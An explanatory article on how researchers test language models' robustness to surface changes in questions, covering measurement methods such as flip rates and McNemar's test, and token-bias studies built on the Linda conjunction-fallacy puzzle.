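# Robustness of language models to surface changes in a question

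## What surface perturbations are and what they are meant to test

A surface perturbation is a change to the wording, names, order or layout of a question that doesn't change how the correct answer is derived. Researchers make such changes to questions they put to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to see whether the models' answers change.

| Version | Question | Options |
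|---|---|---|
| Original | Maria has 3 boxes of 4 pencils and gives away 5 pencils. How many pencils are left? | A: 7, B: 12, C: 17, D: 2 |
| Name swapped | Tomasz has 3 boxes of 4 pencils and gives away 5 pencils. How many pencils are left? | A: 7, B: 12, C: 17, D: 2 |
| Irrelevant sentence added | Maria has 3 boxes of 4 pencils and gives away 5 pencils. Two of the boxes are blue. How many pencils are left? | A: 7, B: 12, C: 17, D: 2 |
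| Options reordered | Maria has 3 boxes of 4 pencils and gives away 5 pencils. How many pencils are left? | A: 12, B: 2, C: 7, D: 17 |

In every row, the same two steps give the answer, 7 pencils, though in the last row the correct option moves from A to C. A child who can do the sum may still make a mistake, but the name Tomasz and the blue boxes shouldn't be the cause. Language models sometimes get one row right and another wrong. Researchers still disagree about how often this happens and what it shows about how the models reach their answers.

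A language model reads and produces text in tokens, units that may be a whole word or part of one. The prompt is the text a user gives the model. Besides the question, it often includes other text, such as one or more solved problems that show what a good answer looks like. These are called few-shot examples, and a prompt with only one of them is a one-shot prompt. The intermediate steps a model writes before its answer are its chain of thought. Since late 2024, developers have also trained reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. This training usually uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs.

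Most test questions come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to compare models. Many benchmarks are public, and developers gather much of their training text from the public internet, so a model may have been trained on the questions or close copies of them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this problem, called contamination, inflates scores.

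### Changes to words and changes to sentences

Perturbations differ in how much text they change. A token-level change alters individual words or characters, such as by swapping a name or number, using a synonym, or introducing a typo. A sentence-level change adds context, paraphrases a whole sentence, or reorders sentences or answer options. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses much the same division for its altered questions from GLUE, a standard set of English-language tasks. One token-level change doubled the word "huge" in a sentence about the population of the Dutch Republic. A sentence-level change to the same item added a meaningless web address to the question. Either change turned a correct answer into a wrong one in all three systems used to search for weak spots.

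Larger edits to a question do not necessarily lower a model's accuracy more. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typos and spacing changes lowered the accuracy of even the largest models tested by several points, and that Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, lost about as much as models whose weights anyone can download. Paraphrases written by a language model change far more of the text, but they lowered scores comparatively little and occasionally raised them. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) similarly found that changes in vocabulary lowered scores more than changes in sentence structure did.

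### What a change preserves

What a perturbation leaves fixed matters more for interpretation than how much text it changes. Three kinds of change are easy to confuse.

Some surface changes preserve a question's meaning. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) asked a question-answering system "How long is the Rhine?" and got 1,230 km. When they added a second question mark, the system answered "more than 1,050,000".

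Other perturbations preserve only the answer. If a traveller tweets to ask an airline to start flying to Cuba, changing "Cuba" to "Canada" changes the request but not the mood, so a program that rates mood should give the same rating. Strictly speaking, the swap from Maria to Tomasz belongs here too, since the new question is about a different person. So does adding a distractor, a sentence or clause that should not affect the answer.

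The remaining kind keeps the solution method but changes the answer. If Maria has 6 boxes instead of 3, she ends up with 19 pencils, by the same multiplication and subtraction. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) makes changes of this kind to 279 hard competition problems, and adds another version of each problem in which a small edit makes the original method fail. One original problem asks for the probability that three people, chosen at random from ten at a round table, sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people, and in 10 of them the three sit together, so the answer is 1/12. With twelve people, the same method gives 12 out of 220. In the version where the method fails, the three give presentations in a set order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must therefore have the middle seat, which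 happens in only a third of the possible orders, so the answer drops to 1/36.

A wrong answer means something different for each kind of edit. If the answer should stay the same, a tester can compare the two outputs without knowing which answer is right. If it should change, the tester has to work out the new answer, and a model that gives the old one may be recalling it instead of solving the problem. An edit that breaks the original solution method is no longer a surface perturbation, and a lower score on it may just mean that the new problem is harder. In Huang and colleagues' test, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, solved 94% of the original problems, 95% of the versions that kept the method and 78% of those that broke it. Huang and colleagues deliberately made the last group harder, so the drop reflects that difficulty as well as any reliance on familiar patterns.

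The number of changed tokens does not determine whether an edit preserves a question's meaning. The round-table edit is short but changes the mathematics, while a paraphrase can replace a large share of the tokens and keep the meaning, as *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Someone has to decide which changes are admissible before "robustness" has a definite meaning.

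### The principle of invariance

The reason for expecting the same answer comes from the psychology of decisions. In *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people reverse their preferences when the same problem is worded differently. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), they set out the principle that these reversals violate, called invariance, which holds that different descriptions of the same choice problem should produce the same preference. Two descriptions count as the same problem if the person choosing would see them that way on reflection, and the choice should match even without that reflection.

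People readily break the rule. In a study that Tversky and Kahneman describe, one group read statistics on two lung cancer treatments as survival rates, and another read the same statistics as death rates. In the survival group, 18% chose radiation therapy, compared with 44% in the mortality group. The effect was no smaller for experienced physicians than for patients.

Tversky and Kahneman also noted that a person who turned every version of a problem into one standard form before judging it would judge all versions the same way. Listeners do something like this with sentences, they wrote, quickly recoding them into a form that no longer separates the active voice from the passive. Similarly, a solver who starts the pencil question by reducing each row to 3 × 4 − 5 drops Maria, Tomasz and the blue boxes before doing any arithmetic.

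Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, extended the principle from choices to reasoning. They assume that a capable reasoner reaches the same conclusion however a task is worded, so its only errors are slips that occur at random across the original and altered versions. If changing some tokens while keeping the logic intact shifts a model's answers in a predictable direction, they call this token bias. They read a strong token bias as a sign that the model relies on superficial patterns. In one test, they replace a celebrity's name with an ordinary one.

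The argument is that a reasoner's answer does not depend on irrelevant features, so if a model's answer does, that is evidence, though not proof, that the model did not reason its way there. The physicians in the cancer study could presumably reason, and Tversky and Kahneman did not conclude otherwise. They concluded that invariance is an essential norm that does not accurately describe what people do. The dispute over whether such models reason centres on how much weight their failures should carry.

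The argument also requires that the change really be irrelevant, and researchers have got this wrong on a large scale. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, examined two well-known programs that swap in synonyms to fool a text classifier. One of them had changed "Great character interaction" in a film review to "Gargantuan character interaction". In another review, a "riveting" film with a "surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling" one with a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". A classifier that switches from positive to negative because of "baffling" is arguably right. Human judges rated how far they agreed that the meaning had survived, and the two programs averaged 3.28 and 2.70 on a scale where 4 means "agree". Morris and colleagues then tightened one program's rules on meaning and grammar until they matched human judgment.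 Its success rate at fooling the classifier fell from over 80% to under 20%, so most of the apparent fragility had come from bad synonyms.

Wang and colleagues had the same problem with a wider range of automatic methods. Only about 10% of the altered examples kept their original label according to at least four out of five annotators, and the researchers had to filter out the rest by hand. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that a large fraction of the words generated by four widely used substitution methods are ungrammatical or change the meaning.

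Even a perfect synonym can change the right answer on some tasks. Morris and colleagues give the example of replacing "why" with "wherefore", which keeps the meaning but changes the right answer if the question is whether a passage is in modern or early modern English.

### From reading comprehension to general-purpose models

Tests of this sort are older than today's chatbots. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) worked with SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They considered paraphrasing too risky because most edits to a sentence change its meaning, so they kept the original text and added a sentence to the end of the paragraph. Their program changed key words in the question ("ABC" to "NBC", "domestic" to "foreign"), picked a false answer of a suitable type and combined the two into a statement. Crowdworkers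 then corrected the grammar and removed any statement that contradicted the true answer. For example, one question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph showed that it was John Elway. After the program added a sentence saying that Jeff Dean "had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", the system being tested answered Jeff Dean.

Across sixteen systems, the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75% to 36% in the worst case, where Jia and Liang used whichever approved sentence hurt the system most on each question. With a randomly chosen sentence, one of the better systems still fell from 80% to 47%, while human readers lost only 3.4 points. Jia and Liang called the weakness overstability, meaning that the systems could not tell a sentence that answers the question from one that shares its words. The Rhine example showed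 nearly the opposite problem, since the system was oversensitive to a change that did not affect the meaning.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin studied that oversensitivity a year later. They generated paraphrases with translation software, then generalised the ones that caused errors into simple rules. Doubling the question mark made a reading system fail on 3% of the questions it had answered correctly. Four rules, including one that introduced the British spelling "colour", together changed more than 10% of the predictions of a system that answers questions about pictures. After retraining on examples altered by the same rules, the picture system's error rate on altered questions fell from 12.6% to 1.4%, with no significant loss of accuracy elsewhere.

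Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short strings of tokens that would cause errors on almost any input. They tested some of these on systems that judge whether one sentence follows from another. On pairs where the second sentence did follow, putting "nobody" in front of it cut accuracy from about 90% to below 1%. This is a weak test of invariance, because adding "nobody" can change the sentence's meaning. It did, however, expose the systems' reliance on known biases in their training data, which the trigger words matched.

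*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a routine procedure called CheckList. It borrows from metamorphic testing in software engineering, which checks how a program's outputs relate to one another when its inputs change. A CheckList invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the output. On three commercial sentiment-analysis services and two research models, swapping a person's name made between 2% and 15% of test cases fail, and swapping a place name made between 6% and 21% fail. CheckList pairs these with directional tests, in which the output should move in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its rating more positive. The pairing is useful because a program that gives every input the same rating would pass every invariance test.

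Each of these systems did one job, and its builders had trained it on a known dataset. General-purpose models take on any task that someone can write into a prompt, and developers seldom publish the vast body of text used to train them. Testers could now vary the instructions and few-shot examples as well, but tracing a failure to the training data became much harder. Because test questions can appear in that data, testers also began using perturbations to check whether a model was solving a problem or remembering its answer. Huang and colleagues tested MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on benchmark problems before and after changes that kept the solution method the same. Its score fell from 32% to 7% on problems from the benchmark's training portion, and rose from 5% to 8% on problems from the test portion. OpenAI's o1-preview, a much stronger model, scored 88% on both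 the original and altered problems.

Jia and Liang wanted to know whether systems understood language. Once models could write out a chain of thought for a long problem, researchers began using the same kind of test to study reasoning. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, trace many of the newer tests to growing doubts about fixed benchmarks, and list reordered options, rearranged premises, renamed characters and resampled numbers among the usual changes. *perturber* (2026), a software tool for altering test questions, offers 68 kinds of change in 11 families. It is meant to give researchers one shared set of definitions, because they have tended to write their own code for typos, paraphrases and other changes, and small differences in that code make their robustness figures hard to compare.

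## How a change in answers is measured

A tester gives the same model both versions of each question and marks the answers. Each matched pair falls into one of four cells, which Jiang and colleagues label as follows.

| | Altered version right | Altered version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | n11 | n12 |
| Original wrong | n21 | n22 |

Of n pairs, the model gets n11 right in both wordings, n12 only in the original wording, and n21 only in the altered wording. Accuracy is (n11 + n12)/n on the originals and (n11 + n21)/n on the altered versions, so the change in accuracy is (n21 − n12)/n. The flip rate, the share of pairs with one right answer and one wrong one, is (n12 + n21)/n.

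The change in accuracy depends on the difference between the two counts, and the flip rate depends on their sum. Accuracy can't change by more than the flip rate, but the flip rate can be high while accuracy stays the same. This happened when Jiang and colleagues replaced a celebrity's name with an ordinary one in 100 probability questions. Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, was given three solved examples and wrote out its steps. It answered 13 questions correctly only with the celebrity's name and 13 only with the ordinary name, so 26% of the pairs flipped and accuracy did not change. *perturber* describes a similar case from 2026, in which replacing words with ones that people easily confuse with them left average accuracy almost unchanged on every model, although around fifty answers changed on each.

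Some researchers also count a switch from one wrong answer to another as a flip, which gives higher rates than this formula does. Under either definition, a model that picks the same wrong answer every time has a flip rate of zero.

### Telling a shift from luck

GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in mid-2024, answered the same 100 celebrity questions without any solved examples. In 3 pairs it was right only with the celebrity's name, and in 19 only with the ordinary name. The flip rate was therefore 22%, and accuracy was 16 points higher with the ordinary name.

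McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, is the usual way to check whether such a gain could be luck. It uses only the 22 flipped pairs, because the other 78 carry no information about which version is easier. If the name makes no difference overall, each flip is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. Among m tosses, the expected number of heads is m/2 and the standard deviation is √m/2. Setting m = n12 + n21 and measuring how many standard deviations n21 lies from its expected value gives

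z = (n21 − m/2) / (√m/2) = (n21 − n12) / √(n21 + n12)

For GPT-4o, z is 16/√22, or 3.41. The exact chance of at least 19 heads in 22 tosses is about 0.0004, or one in 2,300. With ten flips or fewer, the exact calculation is better because z relies on a bell curve, which fits small counts poorly.

Comparing the two accuracy scores without pairing the answers would waste much of this information. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) worked on the same statistical problem in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, which compares models with compressed versions of themselves. They calculate that if accuracy is about 50% and 10% of answers flip, treating the two scores as independent makes the uncertainty look about 2.2 times too large, so a real drop can be mistaken for noise.

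Their results also show why the flip rate can't replace the test. One compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B flipped 8.7% of the answers and was as accurate as the original. Another flipped 9.0% and was 0.8 points less accurate over 25,282 questions, a drop far larger than chance would explain.

### Many tests, and tests with few flips

Jiang and colleagues tested nine models on the celebrity questions with six styles of prompt each, for a total of 54 tests. For each test they computed a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the name made no difference. At the usual threshold of 5%, 54 tests of a change that had no effect would produce two or three "significant" results by chance.

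The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure corrects for this. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with a threshold of 0.05 × k/54. It then finds the highest rank at which the p-value is below its threshold and counts every test up to that rank as significant. This aims to keep false positives to 5% of the significant results on average. GPT-4o's p-value of 0.0004 ranked seventh, where the threshold is 0.0065, so it passes. Of the 54 tests, 19 pass. Jiang and colleagues' table doesn't support their statement that they reject every null hypothesis in this experiment.

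The other 35 tests are not evidence of robustness either. With a one-shot prompt, GPT-4o flipped on only one pair out of 100. That is too few for the test to detect a bias, since it needs at least five flips to get a p-value below 5%, even if they all go in the same direction. One flip in 100 pairs also doesn't establish that flips are rare, because a true flip rate of 4.6% would still produce one flip or none about one time in twenty. Jiang and colleagues make a related point about another of their experiments, where GPT-4o's near-perfect accuracy left almost no flips to analyse. More questions would help. For instance, no flips in 300 pairs would be fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 1%.

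Llama 3 8B has a different kind of null result. Its z is exactly 0, although a quarter of the pairs flipped, because equal numbers flipped in each direction. McNemar's test detects only whether flips in one direction outnumber flips in the other, which is what token bias means, so it misses instability that is balanced between the two.

### How far a score moves by chance

Many researchers publish only accuracy scores, without the paired results, but a reader can still work out how much such a score would vary by chance. If a model has probability p of getting each of N independent questions right, the standard deviation of its score is √(p(1 − p)/N). For p = 0.88 and N = 100, that is 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points. A model whose ability never changes would therefore score between about 82% and 94% on most new sets of 100 comparable questions. Reanalyses of GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that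 puts new names and numbers into arithmetic word problems, depend partly on this spread.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose a tester writes 100 templates and generates 50 versions of each. The formula with N = 5,000 gives a spread of under half a point, which is far too small. A model that can't set up the equation in one template will probably fail most of its 50 versions, so the extra versions add little information about how the model would do on new problems. If r is the correlation between results on two versions of the same template, the 5,000 answers give only as much information as 5,000/(1 + 49r) independent questions. At r = 0.5 that is 196 questions. If every version of a template always gets the same result, it is 100, and the spread is back to 3.2 points.

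### Asking the identical question twice

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so it can give two different answers to the same prompt. If it has a 90% chance of getting a question right each time, then in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of pairs of attempts, one will be right and the other wrong, even though the prompt hasn't changed.

A model's answers can still vary between identical runs when the randomness is turned off. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the order of the operations, which can vary with the hardware and the other requests a machine is handling. When Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B twice with identical settings and no deliberate randomness, 1.3% of the answers flipped. Changing the hardware or the software that served the model, which in theory should make no difference, flipped up to 2.8% of answers.

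In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) gave three OpenAI models questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many school and university subjects. They reordered the answer options and counted any change in the chosen option.

| Model | Answers changed when the same question was repeated | Answers changed when the options were reordered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
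| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Luna was the only model whose answers changed detectably more often with reordering than with repetition. Across the four orderings that Ok and colleagues tried, Luna changed its answer at least once on 34% of the questions. That figure includes random changes, which are more likely over four attempts than over two, and most of the two-attempt rate was present even without reordering.

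Repeating the same question gives a baseline for whether a change matters at all, but finding out whether it matters more than any other edit requires comparing it with other edits. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead paraphrased one sentence in each question, 14.1% changed. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the gender swap is poor evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender. When they applied this kind of comparison to an earlier study of medical questions, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The method still detected gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

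Yang and colleagues also point out that counting flips is a coarse measure. If a model's confidence in "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, its answer stays the same, so the flip rate misses the change. Measures that compare the probabilities themselves detected far smaller effects, but testers can use them only where those probabilities are available.

### Average and worst-case accuracy

A tester who uses several altered versions of each question has to decide how to combine the results. Mean accuracy averages over all the versions. Worst-case accuracy counts a question as correct only if the model gets every version right. If a model has an independent 90% chance of getting each version right, its mean accuracy is 90% for any number of versions, but its worst-case accuracy is 59% over five versions and 35% over ten.

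A worst-case score is hard to interpret without knowing how many versions of each question were tested. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that the drop for CodeGen-16B, an early code-writing model, grew as the number of altered versions rose from one to ten. It recommends five as a compromise between cost and coverage. Jia and Liang's average for sixteen reading systems was also a worst-case score.

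Repeating the original question also lowers a worst-case score, so the comparison with identical prompts matters even more here. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) makes this comparison for two small models. Asking the unchanged question as many times as the altered ones raised the failure rate, but the altered questions raised it further in every setting. The failures also persisted when the researchers asked the models the same altered questions five more times, so chance was not the main cause.

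*Brittlebench* uses a less strict worst-case measure. For each group of perturbations, it reports the drop from the clean benchmark score to the score under the worst perturbation, and the range between the best and worst scores. The worst perturbation is the one with the lowest score across the whole benchmark, whereas the per-question measure can use a different perturbation for each question. The benchmark-wide figure is probably more useful for choosing a prompt format. The per-question figure matters more if an adversary can choose the wording, or if one wrong answer would have serious consequences.

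### Flips caused by meaningless text

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, applied many of these precautions to recent models. They put about 10,000 tokens of gibberish in front of benchmark questions and measured the effect on each question separately. The gibberish consisted of random strings of three to eight letters, such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa", with strings common in English filtered out. It contained nothing that could help or mislead a solver.

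Zhang and colleagues took questions from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU; GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions; and SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual answers. They sampled 500 questions from each except GPQA-Diamond, where 190 were usable. They tested eight models from 2025 and 2026, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting.

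To separate the effect of the gibberish from random variation in the model's answers, the researchers asked each question 20 times without gibberish and 20 times with it, using ten different gibberish texts twice each. They then compared each question's accuracy in the two conditions. Because accuracy can shift by a little or a lot, they defined two measures of the shift rather than reporting the share of questions whose answers flipped. Instability is the average size of the shift, ignoring its direction. Worst-tail degradation is the average drop in accuracy among the tenth of questions that the gibberish hurt most.

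Both measures would come out above zero even if the gibberish had no effect, because 20 answers give only a rough estimate and ranking the questions picks out those that did worst by chance. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise by drawing the answers for both conditions from those given without gibberish, then subtracted it. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, the raw instability was 6.7 points and the noise was 2.1, which leaves 4.6. For their confidence intervals, they resampled whole questions, keeping all the answers to each question together, because repeated answers to one question aren't independent.

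The corrected results for MMLU-Pro, in percentage points after the first column of figures, were:

| Model | Accuracy without gibberish | Change in accuracy | Instability | Drop in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
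| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4% | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1 is the clearest example of a stable average hiding changes in answers. Its average accuracy didn't move, but it lost almost 20 points on its most degraded tenth of questions and made up the loss on others. Accuracy on most questions barely changed, and the most improved and most degraded tenths together accounted for 88% of the total movement. Average accuracy did shift in some cases. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA-Diamond, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 on SimpleQA Verified. Mistral Large 3 had the largest drop on its most degraded tenth, 53 points on GPQA-Diamond.

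Some individual changes are odd. When asked to compute 22/2 + 9, GPT-5.4 answered 20 without the gibberish and 19 with it. When asked which vowel has no vertical axis of symmetry, it chose Z, which isn't a vowel, without the gibberish and E, the correct answer, with it.

The affected questions differed almost completely from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' shifts was 0.00. Their lists of most-degraded questions shared 9% of their combined entries, compared with about 5% for random lists. Noise doesn't explain this, because when Zhang and colleagues split one model's answers into two halves, the shifts in the halves correlated at 0.73 on average. Each model has its own fairly repeatable set of fragile questions, so a tester can't use one model's list to predict another's failures. Ambiguous wording didn't predict the shifts. A model's own uncertainty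 about a question modestly predicted the size of the shift, but not whether the gibberish would help or hurt.

Even 10 tokens of gibberish had some effect, and random web pages or earlier questions and answers also caused instability. Letting the models reason reduced this instability considerably. When GPT-4.1 wrote a chain of thought, its worst-tail drop on MMLU-Pro fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points, and even low reasoning effort removed much of GPT-5.4's instability. The figures in the table therefore probably overstate the instability of models used with reasoning on. At high effort, GPT-5.4 made few of the arithmetic slips, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

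A model can become less stable as it becomes more accurate. Zhang and colleagues compared Gemma 4 12B, an open-weight Google model, before and after the final stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Its accuracy on MMLU rose from 58.5% to 78.5%, but the drop on its worst tenth of questions grew from 24.5 to 40.7 points.

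## Swapping names in familiar reasoning puzzles

Some logic puzzles are so famous that a language model's training data almost certainly included them and their answers. A correct answer to one of these puzzles is weak evidence that the model can reason, since it may have learned which answer goes with which story. Changing the names is an easy way to check. Jiang and colleagues based their study of token bias on this idea, and most of their experiments derive from one puzzle about a woman called Linda.

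### The Linda problem

Tversky and Kahneman published the best-known account of the Linda puzzle in 1983. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement.

About 85% of people choose the second option, which can't be the more probable one. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so whenever the second option is true, the first is true as well. Writing T for "Linda is a bank teller" and F for "Linda is active in the feminist movement",

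P(T and F) = P(T) × P(F given T) ≤ P(T)

because P(F given T) is a probability and can't be more than 1. Suppose Linda has a 5% chance of being a bank teller and, if she is one, a 95% chance of being a feminist. The chance of both is 4.75%, which is still less than 5%. Psychologists call the mistake the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people were judging how well each option matched the description, and a feminist bank teller sounds more like Linda than a bank teller does.

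GPT-4o could explain all this in 2024. Jiang and colleagues wanted to know whether such models would apply the rule to questions that didn't look like the famous one.

### Six kinds of change

The researchers generated hundreds of new questions, using GPT-4 to write much of the text from lists of occupations, news stories, medical symptoms and celebrities. Some were conjunction questions like the Linda problem, and others were syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. They tested nine models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, three Llama models, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Mistral Large. The prompts contained zero, one or three solved examples, and some asked for step-by-step reasoning.

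Jiang and colleagues framed each experiment as a hypothesis about which changes to a question should not affect a genuine reasoner, and used McNemar's test to check whether accuracy shifted. The counts below come from their appendix tables.

| Change | Matched pairs | Significant tests | Direction of the significant shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting detail in the longer option replaced by an irrelevant one | 400 | 51 of 54 | Accuracy rose |
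| Linda in the solved example replaced by Bob | 500 | 16 of 18 | Accuracy fell |
| Celebrity's name replaced by an ordinary one | 100 | 19 of 54 | Accuracy rose |
| "All" and "some" replaced by other wordings | 200 | 23 of 54 | Accuracy fell |
| Premises attributed to reputable sources | 200 | 36 of 54 | Fell in 16, rose in 20 |
| Hint added to the prompt | 800 | 36 of 36 | Accuracy rose |

Only some of these are surface perturbations in the strict sense, and few of them change a name and nothing else.

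### Tempting details and famous names

The first experiment keeps the conjunction but replaces the detail that makes it tempting with an irrelevant one. In one example, Kai is a community leader of Pacific Islander descent who is passionate about his heritage. The shorter option is that he works in law enforcement. The longer option adds that he takes part in cultural preservation organisations or, in the altered version, that he learns to play the ukulele. The shorter option is correct in both versions. The ukulele is an odd choice of irrelevant hobby, since it is associated with Hawaii.

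With a plain prompt, GPT-4o answered only the original question correctly in 5 of the 400 pairs and only the altered one in 360. In the other 35 pairs, it got both right or both wrong, so it answered at most 40 of the original questions correctly and at least 360 of the altered ones. It therefore failed at least 90% of the original questions, which were new problems of the same type as the Linda problem, even though it could explain the Linda problem itself.

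Adding three solved examples to the prompt almost eliminated the problem. The counts fell to 0 and 1, with near-perfect accuracy on both versions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning as well brought much of the problem back, with counts of 3 and 72. GPT-4o was able to pick the right option, so its errors with the plain prompt had another cause.

*Meaningless is better* (2024) describes a method that replaces the suggestive words in a prompt with meaningless labels. The method improved models' answers on tasks that included a Linda-type question.

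Celebrity names can also make the wrong answer tempting. One question supposes that Taylor Swift will tour again in 2027 and asks which is more likely: that her first show is a flop, or that it is a flop but she eventually sells over a million tickets for the tour. The altered version changes "Taylor Swift" to "Lauren". The following invented probabilities illustrate the effect of the name.

| Event | Taylor Swift | Lauren |
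|---|---|---|
| First show flops | 2% | 30% |
| First show flops, and the tour sells a million tickets | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| First show flops, and the tour doesn't sell a million tickets | 0.1% | 29.7% |

It is easy to believe that Swift would sell a million tickets and very hard to believe that an unknown Lauren would. The name therefore changes the difference in probability between the first two rows. It can't change their order, because every case covered by the second row is also covered by the first, so a solver can apply the rule without knowing who is touring.

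The models did better with the ordinary name, Lauren. The largest gain was Claude 3 Sonnet's with a plain prompt, where it answered only the Lauren version correctly in 33 pairs and only the other version correctly in 4, a rise of 29 points. But the effect depended heavily on the prompt: it was significant in 13 of 18 tests without solved examples and in only 6 of 36 with them. Accuracy was higher with Lauren in 47 of the 54 tests. Those tests reuse the same 100 questions, so they aren't 54 separate pieces of evidence, but the effect is probably real for models answering without examples.

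### What "more likely" means

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig objected to the Linda problem itself. In everyday speech, "probable" can also mean "plausible" or "supported by evidence", and the description of Linda matters a great deal under those meanings. Listeners also assume that a speaker includes details for a reason. If only one option mentions feminism, a listener may take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist, and the longer option can then easily be more probable.

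Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule out that last reading by rewording the first option to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was a feminist activist. The error became less common, but 57% of people still made it. Other researchers found the error even when people bet real money. In one experiment, errors fell to around 20% when researchers asked how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers, but this change of format made no difference in other experiments. The alternative readings probably explain only some of the human errors.

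For language models, the objection is stronger than it first appears, because comparing matched pairs doesn't remove the ambiguity in the celebrity test, even though both versions use the same wording. Suppose a model takes "her first show is a flop" to mean that the tour never recovers. It is then comparing the second and third rows of the table, where the longer option is more likely for Swift (1.9% against 0.1%) and the shorter one is more likely for Lauren (29.7% against 0.3%). The model would change its answer with the name, as observed, while reasoning soundly from its reading of the question. A "whether or not" version would help separate the two explanations, but Jiang and colleagues didn't run one.

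They also tested two hints. The weak hint identifies the question as a Linda problem about the conjunction fallacy. The strong hint explains the rule and includes an instruction to ignore the background story. Both hints improved accuracy in every test. For GPT-4 Turbo, with the weak hint and no solved example, 386 pairs flipped towards the correct answer and 8 flipped away from it.

Jiang and colleagues compare this to a student who needs the steps written on the exam paper. The comparison fits the strong hint, which states the method, but not the weak hint, which only names the fallacy. A student who improves on hearing a theorem's name evidently already knows the theorem. Similarly, these models could often apply the rule but missed that the question required it. They may not have recognised the structure under an unfamiliar story, or they may have read "more likely" in its everyday sense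 until the prompt ruled that out. Solved examples also show what the questioner means, which may partly explain why they reduced the celebrity effect.

### Replacing Linda with Bob

The second experiment keeps the test questions the same and changes the solved example in the prompt, which is either the Linda problem or a puzzle about Bob. Mistral Large answered 286 questions correctly only after the Linda example and 18 only after Bob's, a difference of 54 percentage points. For Llama 3 70B, the counts were 253 and 18. GPT-4o showed no significant difference when it answered directly (14 against 18), but it did when it reasoned step by step (64 against 22).

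These are some of the largest effects in the study, and Jiang and colleagues attribute them to the name "Linda". That is hard to accept given the full text of the Bob example in their appendix, which changes more than the name. Bob is 29, studied environmental science, cycles and volunteers at park clean-ups. The two options are that he works for a renewable energy company, and that he does so and belongs to an environmental group. The biography is new, and the job suits Bob, unlike Linda's job as a bank teller. The question also asks which option is "more possible" rather than "more probable".

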